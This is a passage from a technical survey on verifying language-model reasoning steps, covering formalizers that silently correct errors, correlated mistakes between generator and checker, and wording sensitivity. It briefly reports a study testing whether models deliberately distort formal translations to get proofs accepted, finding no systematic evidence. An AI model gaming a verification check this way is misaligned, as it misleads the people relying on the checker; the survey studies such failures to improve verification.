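Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained as formalizers (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). Of the trained formalizers, Goedel was best at translating correct steps. It had the lowest overall rate of error induction, and on the three harder problem sets it was the only one with a translation failure rate under 10%. But it also had the highest rate of silent correction, especially on those three sets.

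They think this is a side effect of training. Formalizers learn to produce statements that can be proved, and most of the original statements in their training material are true. Fixing a slip in a textbook exercise helps someone who wants a proof of the exercise, but in a step checker it removes the errors the checker is supposed to find.

A formalizer that produces no usable translation for half of the spoiled steps can silently correct at most the other half. Goedel fails less often, so it has more opportunities to correct an error, and this may also explain some of its lead over the weaker formalizers.

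A second set of spoiled steps, made by a program using fixed rules such as changing the last number or swapping an operator, gives some support to the training explanation. On the three harder sets, the share of spoiled steps that Goedel's translations led to being proved was 9 to 11 percentage points higher with these errors than with those written by GPT-5.2. For the other trained formalizers, the share rose by 5 points or less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that a strong model could notice and fix the rule-based errors more easily. The rules also left some steps true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", but this would raise the share for every formalizer, not just for Goedel.

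All four general-purpose models silently corrected mistakes less often than the trained ones, even though some also failed less often. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower U than Goedel on every problem set. Specialised training may not fully explain the difference, because the general-purpose models are also much larger and had a different prompt. That prompt told them not to correct mistakes and included an example in which 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365 stays as written. The study did not test how much of the difference came from this instruction. Cornish and colleagues propose training formalizers on wrong statements, which might also help.

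U is a poor basis for choosing a formalizer for a step checker. Goedel had the best U of the four trained formalizers because it produced so few unusable translations, even though it corrected the most errors. An unusable translation leaves the step undecided, but a silent correction makes the checker accept a wrong step because the corrected version has a valid proof. C is therefore the better measure for comparing formalizers when false accepts are the main concern.

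### Repairs that remove the student's mistake

The errors in FaithformBench are artificial, but *LeanSide* (October 2026) shows the same problem with mistakes students made in a linear algebra course. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%), so wrong steps were about eleven times as likely to be mistranslated.

In 12 cases the cause was a repair loop. When a Lean statement doesn't compile, the system sends the error message back to a language model, which tries again. In one kind of mistake, the student leaves out a transpose, the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and so multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't express such a product, so the model could make the statement compile only by putting the transpose back. It did so despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

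Many systems, including Safe and VeriCoT, use such loops because models often write Lean or SMT-LIB code with harmless errors. But a compiler error can come from either the formalizer's code or the original step. A safer loop would allow changes to syntax but stop if the code would compile only with a change to the mathematics. The system could then report that the step has no usable translation and include the compiler's message. A language model would still have to decide whether it was changing the syntax or the mathematics.

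The other main cause was vague writing. When a student's step was ambiguous, trivial or not really a claim, the formalizer often produced a stronger claim than the student intended. This can turn a harmless remark into a claim the prover can't prove.

### When the text and the checker use different conventions

A checker can also give the wrong verdict because it treats missing information differently than the text does. Suppose a timetable lists trains at 8 and 10 o'clock, and a traveller concludes that there is no train at 9 because the timetable would have listed it. This is *closed-world* reasoning, which treats anything that the available facts don't establish as false. Lean uses classical logic, in which a statement isn't false just because the available facts don't establish it. Lean can prove that there is no 9 o'clock train only with a further premise, such as that the timetable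 lists every train.

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, measured the effect on fact-and-rule puzzles with closed-world labels. They used a rule-based program instead of a language model to translate 187 questions into Lean. Lean proved 104 of the 105 claims labelled true (99.0%) but disproved only 30 of the 82 labelled false (36.6%).

The gap was widest in puzzles from which the researchers had removed an essential rule. Lean disproved none of the 20 false claims there, because removing the rule left the claims unsupported but not contradicted. In puzzles with contradictory facts, Lean disproved 18 of 30. That figure is hard to interpret, since in classical logic any claim and its opposite can be proved from contradictory premises.

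A generator that follows a puzzle's closed-world rules can therefore write correct steps that Lean can neither prove nor disprove. Adding the premise that the listed facts are complete would fix this for a puzzle or a timetable, but it would be dangerous for a medical record, where an allergy may be missing because nobody asked about it. Bao and colleagues kept Lean for claims labelled true and used a separate rule-following program for the rest.

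Contracts also leave a lot unsaid. *Know Your Limits* compared language models with solver-based checking on real contracts. The models often relied on assumptions that were not in the text, while the solver-based methods required strict validity and drew fewer conclusions. The models were more accurate, so the answer key probably depended on some of the same assumptions.

### Faults in the reference translations

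Comparing a formalizer's output with published reference translations is an unreliable test because those references contain many errors. *Ground False* audited 367 translations in ProofNet, a widely used set of university-level exercises in Lean. It found that 104 (28%) were mathematically false and another 100 (27%) were unfaithful without being false. Scoring a formalizer against these references would reward it for reproducing their mistakes and could penalize correct translations.

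*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, audits five Lean benchmarks and modified copies of them. Programs that scanned the statements produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 are mechanically confirmed by evidence such as a counterexample, a theorem with impossible premises or an unsound axiom (an added assumption from which Lean could prove falsehoods). The rest may include harmless ones. An earlier workshop paper by Ammanamanchi and Bhat, *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, lists omitted side conditions and incomplete translations among the common problems.

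Some of the reference translations have since improved. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues released a corrected version of ProofNet in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. They also released 3,752 annotated examples for testing automatic measures of translation quality, and introduced one such measure, BEq+, which correlates strongly with human judgement. BEq+ and similar methods try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to the reference. They can help a developer choose a formalizer, but they can't check a step that a generator has just written, because such a step has no reference translation.

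### Translating the formal statement back

A new step has no reference translation to check against, so it needs a different test. One option is to have a language model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original step. If the formalizer had changed Ana's "9 dollars back" to 8, the back-translation would also have 8, and a reader would see the difference.

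*LeanSide* relies on students to make this comparison. The model that writes the return translation sees the Lean code and any error message but not the student's proof, so it can't repeat what the student wrote. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. A silent correction can be useful if someone sees it. In 11 revisions, a student found a mistake because the displayed statement corrected what they had written.

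Students failed to notice three unfaithful translations, and each time their next revision was unproductive. In most of these cases, the system had proved the altered statement and shown a green mark beside it. Students tended to look first at steps with error messages, so silently correcting a faulty step drew their attention away from it.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, replace the reader with a solver. Their method has four stages:

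1. A language model translates the original sentence into a formula.
2. A separate call, which sees only the formula, translates it back into English.
3. A third call translates that English into a second formula.
4. The solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which they differ.

The fourth stage needs no language model, but it doesn't use the original sentence. In Ana's case, the change would be 8 in the first formula, the English version and the second formula, so the solver would find the two formulas equivalent and the silent correction would pass. The method is better at exposing ambiguous English or formulas that are hard to describe. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that it misses an error that appears in both formulas, such as a condition that the first translation drops and the second therefore lacks.

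The test used 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law. On the first attempt, between 45% and 67% of rules produced equivalent formulas, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas differed, a language model compared both formulas and both English versions, classified one of the translations as faulty and triggered a repair. After up to three rounds of repair, between 79% and 86% of rules produced equivalent formulas.

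The repair stage depends heavily on that judgement. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as faulty in 83% of rounds on traffic law and 97% on wildlife law. The researchers had prompted it to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When they removed that instruction and repeated the initial diagnosis, the share fell from 84% to 9% on traffic law and from 96% to 16% on wildlife law. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the diagnosis instead, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules ended with equivalent formulas.

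To check whether equivalent formulas were also faithful, they used a small language model to compare each original rule with its translation back into English. Across all the repair methods they tried, the model judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, but far from a guarantee. The small model makes mistakes on legal text, so 16% is not a reliable error rate.

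### Testing what the statement implies

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests a translation by checking what follows from it. A language model reads the original statement and writes *probes*, statements that should or should not follow from it. A formalizer translates the probes into Lean, and a prover tests whether the translation being tested implies them. In Ana's step, she gets 9 dollars back, which implies that she gets more than 8. The altered translation, in which she gets exactly 8 dollars back, does not imply this, so the probe exposes the change.

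To make the probes better at catching errors, a program first produces a wrong version of the original statement, for example by leaving out a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". The language model then looks for probes that distinguish the two versions. The score depends on how many probes give the expected result. A translation is accepted if its score is high, rejected if it is low, and sent for human review if it is in between.

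On the researchers' own benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful translations. The comparison favours the probes, because the benchmark's labels cover the same four kinds of change that the probes are designed to find.

The method also has a logical limit. Any two theorems imply each other, because a true conclusion follows from any premise, so a perfect prover would derive the same consequences from 2 + 2 = 4 as from the Pythagorean theorem. The probes can tell two theorems apart only because the prover is limited (it has 30 seconds and a small set of tactics) or because the expected answers use a looser, everyday sense of "follows". A better prover could therefore make the test worse at distinguishing theorems. The limit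 doesn't apply to silent correction, because the original claim is false and the translation is true, so some probe will separate them.

One language model still writes the probes and predicts which should follow, and another translates them. If both models misread the original sentence in the same way as the formalizer, the probes will agree with the bad translation. Mohammad and Sheikh also note that no probe can reveal a difference in notation that doesn't affect what can be proved.

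### Asking a model to compare the two

The easiest test is to show a language model the step and the formal statement and ask whether they mean the same thing. Unlike a comparison of two formulas, this test uses the original sentence, so the model may detect that the translation changed a 9 to an 8. It can also catch semantic drift, such as when the correct claim that a line segment is 13 units long is translated as 13 = 13.

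However, the judge has to know the conventions of the formal language as well as the mathematics. The only change in Kimina's theorem was one symbol for the type of x, and the judge would have to work out that this made the premise impossible. For the equation about n, it would have to know how Lean divides natural numbers. A missing condition is even harder to catch, because language models often overlook omissions in ordinary reasoning.

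A judge can also reject correct translations, as GPT-5.2 did in *Beyond Compilation*. Asking the judge to say how the translation differs from the original step, then testing that claim with a prover, would filter out some mistaken objections. For instance, if the judge objects that the premises cannot all be true, the prover can try to derive a contradiction from them.

A model might also distort a translation on purpose to get a proof accepted. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that they did it systematically when the same model wrote both the formal premises and the proof. The study covered only these two models, and its result doesn't rule out accidental mistranslation.

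### Bugs in the checking program

Even a faithful translation can get the wrong verdict if the solver or proof assistant has a bug, as Lean's kernel once did. Some shortcuts also require users to trust code outside the kernel. Lean's `native_decide`, for example, runs compiled code and accepts the result, so a compiler bug could make Lean accept a false theorem.

The surrounding scripts can fail in simpler ways. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Bao and colleagues found that the program then finishes without reporting an error. A script that checks only for errors would count the missing proof as a success.

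*ProofGate* audited 635 proofs by two AI provers for miniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean. All 635 passed when the audit trusted both the compiler and the kernel. When it trusted only the kernel, 11 of the 197 proofs by Kimina-Prover failed, all because they used `native_decide`, while all 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 still passed. On the miniF2F test problems, an automatic comparison of the English and Lean texts flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items as mismatched. That is within 1.2 points of a rate from expert annotation, but the comparison and the experts may not have flagged the same items. In this audit, the proofs were much more reliable than the translations of the problems into Lean.

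## Testing whether the checker repeats the generator's errors

Most of the checks described so far use a language model to judge a step or translate it. That model may be the one that wrote the step, or one trained on much the same text. If the generator and checker misread a problem in the same way, the checker will probably accept the mistake. A *shared error* is a generator's mistake that the checker misses more often than it would if the two failed independently. A false-accept rate can't be used to measure how many errors are shared, because a checker can also accept a wrong step for other reasons.

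### Three reasons for accepting a wrong step

Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own wrong steps but only 33% of model B's. A may be biased toward accepting its own errors, or its errors may be harder for any checker to catch. We can only tell which by having B check the same steps. The table gives two results that B might produce.

| | Accepts of A's errors | Accepts of B's errors |
|---|---|---|
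| Checker A | 60% | 33% |
| Checker B, if A's errors are simply harder to catch | 50% | 25% |
| Checker B, if each model goes easy on itself | 33% | 60% |

If B accepts 50% of A's errors and 25% of its own, A's errors are harder for both checkers to detect, and A is slightly more lenient than B towards errors from either model. Neither checker is especially lenient towards its own errors. If B instead accepts 33% of A's errors and 60% of its own, each checker is more lenient towards its own errors.

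The odds of acceptance, meaning the accepted share divided by the rejected share, make the comparison exact. A share of 60% becomes 1.5 and 33% becomes 0.5, so A's odds are three times as high for its own errors as for B's. If A's errors are simply harder, B's odds are also three times as high for A's errors as for its own (1 compared with 1/3). Dividing A's ratio by B's then gives 1, which means no extra leniency. If each model is more lenient toward its own errors, B's odds for A's errors are only a third of its odds for its own, and 3 divided by 1/3 is 9. Both models' leniency contributes to the 9, so if they are equally lenient, the odds ratio for each is √9 = 3.

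### The crossed design

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, applied this method to six small open-weight models that can read images. The questions came from five sets of medical images, and a typical one might ask what a scan shows or on which side of the body. The experiment had four stages:

1. Each model answered the questions.
2. The researchers kept the wrong answers and froze them, so that every checker would see the same text.
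3. Each model judged the wrong answers from all six models, with the same prompt, in a new conversation, and without being told who had written them.
4. A statistical model estimated how lenient each checker was overall, how hard each generator's errors were to catch, and how much more readily each checker accepted its own.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker would otherwise accept half of a set of errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises that to 70%, and 8.53 raises it to 90%. The models also often accepted errors in general. When they checked their own answers, they accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones.

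The odds ratio doesn't explain why a model accepts its own errors. Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since the checkers didn't know who had written an answer. A simpler explanation is that a model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, while some of the other models' wrong answers come from questions it can answer. Either way, a developer who wants to catch errors has the same problem. Questions about medical images depend on noticing small visual details, so the odds ratios for deductive steps could be quite different.

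The most comparable data on mathematical proofs come from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). Three models wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. The same three models then graded all the proofs, with access to a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points above (+) or below (−) the experts each model scored the proofs on average.

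| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Each grader's scores differed most from the experts' on its own proofs, by an average of 1.12 to 1.62 points. o3 scored its own proofs too low, so leniency towards itself doesn't explain its gap. All three graders scored Gemini's proofs too high, so part of Gemini's +1.42 on its own proofs must come from the proofs rather than from such leniency.

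The graders overscored their own proofs by an average of 0.68 points and other models' proofs by 0.30. Every grader and every generator counts equally in both averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels out general leniency and generally overrated proofs. The remaining 0.38 points is the extra credit graders gave their own proofs. That is modest on a seven-point scale, and with only three models it could be partly chance. Because the graders gave scores rather than verdicts, these figures can't be converted into a false-accept rate.

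### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of wrong steps, and a step passes only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong steps pass. In general, if each has a false-accept rate of α and their verdicts on wrong steps have a correlation of ρ, the share that passes is

α² + ρα(1 − α).

If two checkers each accept 20% of wrong steps and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of wrong steps, three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The second checker therefore accepts 60% of the wrong steps that the first one accepted.

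The correlation has to be measured only on wrong steps. Across all steps, two checkers with unrelated mistakes would still agree most of the time, because both accept most of the correct steps.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this to any number of checks. In Han's theory, each error has its own probability *a* of getting past the checker on a given attempt. An obvious slip might have *a* = 0.01 and a subtle misreading *a* = 0.95. An error passes *k* checks with probability *aᵏ*, so the overall false-accept rate is the average of *aᵏ* over all the errors. For two checks, that is the average of *a*², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of *a*. The correlation is therefore

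ρ = Var(a) / [α(1 − α)],

where α is now the average of *a*. If every error is equally hard to catch, the variance is zero and the checks are independent. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the more the verdicts are correlated.

The table applies the theory to a checker that accepts 20% of wrong steps. In the column for a correlation of 0.5, the values of *a* follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. In the last column, a tenth of errors always pass, and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of passing each check.

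| Checks that must all accept | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | A tenth of errors always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

Extra checks become less useful because the errors that passed earlier checks tend to be ones the checker can't catch. If a tenth of errors always pass, repeating the check can't bring the false-accept rate below 10%.

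Repeated checks can even make the accepted answers less accurate. Han gives an example in which half of all answers are correct and the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and 67% of correct ones. After one check, 69% of accepted answers are correct. This rises to 79% after five checks but falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, some wrong answers pass almost every time but very few correct ones do, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster. Rejecting a proof when any run finds an error worked well with a small number of runs, but it could eventually have this effect as more runs are added.

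A developer can estimate the correlation by collecting the generator's wrong steps and running the checker twice on each. Suppose that, of 200 wrong steps, the checker accepts 24 both times, 32 once and 144 never. The false-accept rate is (2 × 24 + 32) / 400 = 20%, and the share that passes both checks is 24/200 = 12%. The correlation is then (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

Two runs are not enough to predict how many errors would get through ten. In the table, the checker with a correlation of 0.5 lets through slightly more errors after two checks than the one with a permanent blind spot, but only a third as many after ten. Han simulated one checker that always accepted a particular tenth of errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. Their results looked almost identical with five runs per error, and it took 50 runs to tell them apart clearly.

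Han tested these methods only on simulated data and knew of no one who had measured the correlation for a real generator and checker. The theory also assumes that the checks are interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one model better than a mix of different models.

### Repeating the check with the same model

In an early experiment by Ling and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo checked each step of its own solutions to simple addition and subtraction problems, and a majority vote over several runs decided whether the step was valid. Increasing the number of votes per step from one to ten raised the share of wrong solutions it caught from 38% to 40%, or one more solution out of 50.

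Taking a majority vote over ten runs hardly changed the share of errors caught, which stayed near 38%. If each run had an independent 38% chance of catching an error, the vote would have caught only about 13% of them. So GPT-3.5-turbo probably caught some errors in almost every run and missed others in almost every run. Voting helped more on correct chains, where the false-reject rate fell from 14% to 8%, apparently because more of those rejections were random slips, which a vote can remove.

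The "pennies" misreading may be an error that no vote would fix. In its first step, GPT-3.5-turbo converted the girl's 10 quarters into 250 pennies and added her 17 actual pennies to get 267. The same model then accepted this step.

This case alone doesn't show that the checker shared the misreading. The step's arithmetic was correct, and the prompt left out the question because the step cited only the premise about the coins the girl had at the start. Another model might have accepted the step too. Ling and colleagues would have had to give several models the same prompt to find out, as in the crossed design.

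A model may also fail to correct an error because of where the error appears in the conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took solutions with mistakes in them and put each one either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The words were the same in both places. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply) / (success rate when it is in the user's message).

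The blind spot is the relative gap between a model's success rates at correcting the user's errors and its own, so a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Han incorrectly cites this as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking. The models also hadn't made the errors counted as their own, because Tsui had inserted them.

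Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must have been able to fix many of the errors they had left uncorrected. A step checker can avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation and presenting the step as someone else's. Jin and colleagues did this, but their models were still lenient toward their own errors.

Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the same model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, it may not have been able to produce the right answer. Checking in a new conversation therefore removes one cause of missed errors but doesn't help with most of the errors the model can't recognise.

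### Checking with a different model

If repeated runs of one model miss the same errors, another model might catch them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, those of related models, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of checking as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct.

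For the strongest models, the gain was largest when they checked solutions from other families and close to zero when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from other families. Extra training in reasoning had a similar effect on two generations of Qwen models, which became better at checking other families but accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

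Some of this difference may come from the choice of generators. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, while the average for other families includes many weak generators. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that weak generators make errors that are easier to catch. Weak generators also have more room to improve, since a generator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. The averages therefore reflect both how lenient a model is towards its own errors and how hard the errors are to catch.

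Lu and colleagues also tested this more directly by measuring how similar each pair of models' solutions were, leaving out self-checks. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong solutions the checker accepted, both within model families and between them. Strong models may also write similar solutions, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of difficulty. But it suggests that developers should look for a checker that solves problems differently from the generator, not just a different model.

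Models from different companies can make very similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
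| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. In one odd case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. High agreement may therefore reflect hard questions as much as shared training. But such agreement does harm when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because the key counted a wrong answer as right whenever the strong model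 had made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues compared answers rather than the verdicts a step checker gives. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to step checking. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people.

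The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

As more judges with the same correlation were added, the effective number of independent judges would approach 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

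Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before they answered raised the average correlation to 0.456.

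Kohli's sample included many sentence pairs that people disagree about, for which the majority opinion is a doubtful standard. But even on the 179 pairs with at least 80% agreement among people, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. The "two votes" figure applies to a majority vote or an average. It doesn't give the false-accept rate of a rule that requires every judge to accept, which depends on how many errors every judge accepts.

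### A test of a second reviewer

These studies don't show whether a developer who can run two checks should use the same model twice or add a different one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

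| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 7 to 22, but GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, while Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether using a different model helped or only using a stronger one.

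Other comparisons also found no clear effect. In single reviews, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude on a score that combines missed errors with false alarms, but the difference wasn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored lower than Claude did on its own work. Claude did best on code, while all the outside reviewers did better on tutorials.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed some of the same errors. Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, about 36% of the errors would have been missed by both models. The actual share was 43%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

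The data have several problems, most of which Song reports openly:

- Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because 92% of the descriptions in it appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.
- Song had no original model output for the other Claude reviews and treats them as unverified.
- Claude's three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which runs are paired.
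- A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, partly by comparing words, and nobody checked its matches by hand.
- The list of errors was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have missed some errors that Claude found.

The last problem could explain part of GPT-5.4's advantage. Planted errors may also differ from the generator's own mistakes, which are the ones a checker with the same weakness would miss.

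### Asking a different question

Changing the checker's task can also make it more independent of the generator. One common suggestion is to hide the proposed answer, have the checker solve the problem again, and compare the two answers. Jin and colleagues tried this with answers they knew to be wrong, and in 79.0% of cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. As a check, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which was worse than asking directly whether the answer was right.

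They had more success with a narrower question. Their method, MirageCheck, works on answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model solves the question again without seeing the answer, which may produce a rival answer.
2. It turns the disagreement into a specific question about the image.
3. A new session answers that question without seeing either of the two answers.
4. Another session decides which answer the observation supports. The original answer passes only if the observation supports it.

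MirageCheck lowered the average false-accept rate to 40%, but the published averages imply that the false-reject rate rose from about 16% to 38%. It tells right answers from wrong ones better than the ordinary check does, but much of the fall in false accepts comes from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. It also uses the same model at every stage, so it can't correct a detail that the model consistently sees wrongly.

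Lu and colleagues also found that, across their nine sets of problems, checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid means looking for repeated digits, which takes much less skill than filling it in. But to check a claim about chemistry, a model usually needs the same knowledge it would use to make the claim, and if that knowledge is wrong, both the claim and the check will be wrong.

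### How far formal checking escapes

Formal checkers, such as solvers and proof kernels, do not learn from the text used to train the generator. If the reasoning is translated faithfully into formal language, there is no reason to expect the checker to fail on the same steps where the generator makes errors of calculation or logic.

But the kernel checks only the formal statement, which depends on how the formalizer interprets the words. In the "pennies" problem, a formalizer that also treated pennies as a unit of money could write 10 × 25 + 17 = 267, and Lean would accept it because the equation is true. This differs from silent correction because the formalizer repeats the generator's misreading instead of repairing it.

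If the formalizer works only from the generator's restatement of the problem, the formal version will contain any misreading in that restatement. A step based on the misreading would pass even with a perfect formalizer, since it follows from the premises as the generator wrote them. A formalizer that also uses the original question could catch the conflict, but only if it interprets the question correctly. If it repeats the misreadings behind a tenth of the wrong steps, and the resulting statements are provable, the false-accept rate can't fall below 10%, even with a stronger prover.

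None of the formalizer studies described earlier measured how often this happens. FaithformBench comes closest, because GPT-5.2 wrote the spoiled steps and was also one of the formalizers. But GPT-5.2 was told to spoil those steps, so the errors weren't its own misunderstandings. Because only one model wrote errors, the benchmark also can't separate a model's leniency towards its own errors from the other two explanations. The errors in *LeanSide* came from students. In *Prove What You Can*, the models translated their own steps, the arrangement most likely to repeat a misreading, but the study didn't compare their translations with other models' translations of the same steps.

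A crossed design would answer this question. Researchers would collect natural misreadings from several generators and have each model translate all of them, using the original question but without being told which model wrote each step. Experts would write a correct formal version of each step for comparison. Researchers would then measure how often a translation turns a wrong step into a provable statement, and whether this happens more often when the same model wrote and translated the step.

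In the meantime, a developer could use a different model as the formalizer, or have two models translate the question separately and use a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because both models could make the same mistake. Kohli's judges came from seven companies and still made many of the same mistakes when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and a formalizer needs much the same skill.

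## Testing whether the wording of a step changes the verdict

A generator can word the same inference in many ways, and a checker that judges the inference should give every version the same verdict. If the verdict changes with the wording, the checker's error rates apply only to steps worded like those in its test set.

### The wording test and its reverse

To test whether wording changes a checker's verdict, a developer takes steps that experts have labelled, writes several versions of each with the same meaning, and runs the checker on all of them. The reverse test keeps the style fixed and changes one logical detail, so that a valid step becomes a wrong one. A checker needs to pass both tests, since one that accepted every step would pass the first.

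Here is a valid step in three styles:

- **Plain:** Every ticket sold on Monday was returned. Ticket 14 was sold on Monday, so it was returned.
- **Textbook:** It is given that every ticket sold on Monday was returned. Since ticket 14 was sold on Monday, we conclude that it was returned.
- **Terse:** Every Monday ticket was returned; 14 is one, so it was too.

Changing "every" to "most" makes the step wrong in all three styles, because ticket 14 could be an exception. An imaginary checker might give these verdicts:

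| Style | "Every" (valid) | "Most" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | accept | reject |
| Textbook | accept | accept |
| Terse | reject | reject |

The checker wrongly rejects a valid step written in the terse style and wrongly accepts an invalid step written in the textbook style. It detects the difference between "every" and "most" only in the plain style.

With a larger sample, the developer can calculate a *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when the wording does. The direction of the flips also matters because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the false-accept rate. Suppose that rewording 200 wrong steps changes 18 verdicts from reject to accept and 6 from accept to reject. The flip rate is 24/200, or 12%, and the false-accept rate rises by (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points. If 12 verdicts had changed in each direction, the false-accept rate would have stayed the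 same, and the developer could not have detected the 24 flips by comparing false-accept rates alone.

Some verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore ask each question twice in each of two wordings. If a checker changes 4% of its verdicts when the same prompt is repeated and 12% when the prompt is reworded, the wording accounts for about 8 points. This subtraction can make a very erratic checker look stable, because its verdicts already change so often on repeated prompts that rewording can add few further changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results where a model gives the same verdict on a repeated prompt less than 90% of the time.

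### Keeping the meaning the same

A careless paraphrase can change the logic. "Every Monday ticket was returned, so ticket 14 was too" sounds like the terse version above, but it omits that ticket 14 was sold on Monday, so a checker might be right to reject it.

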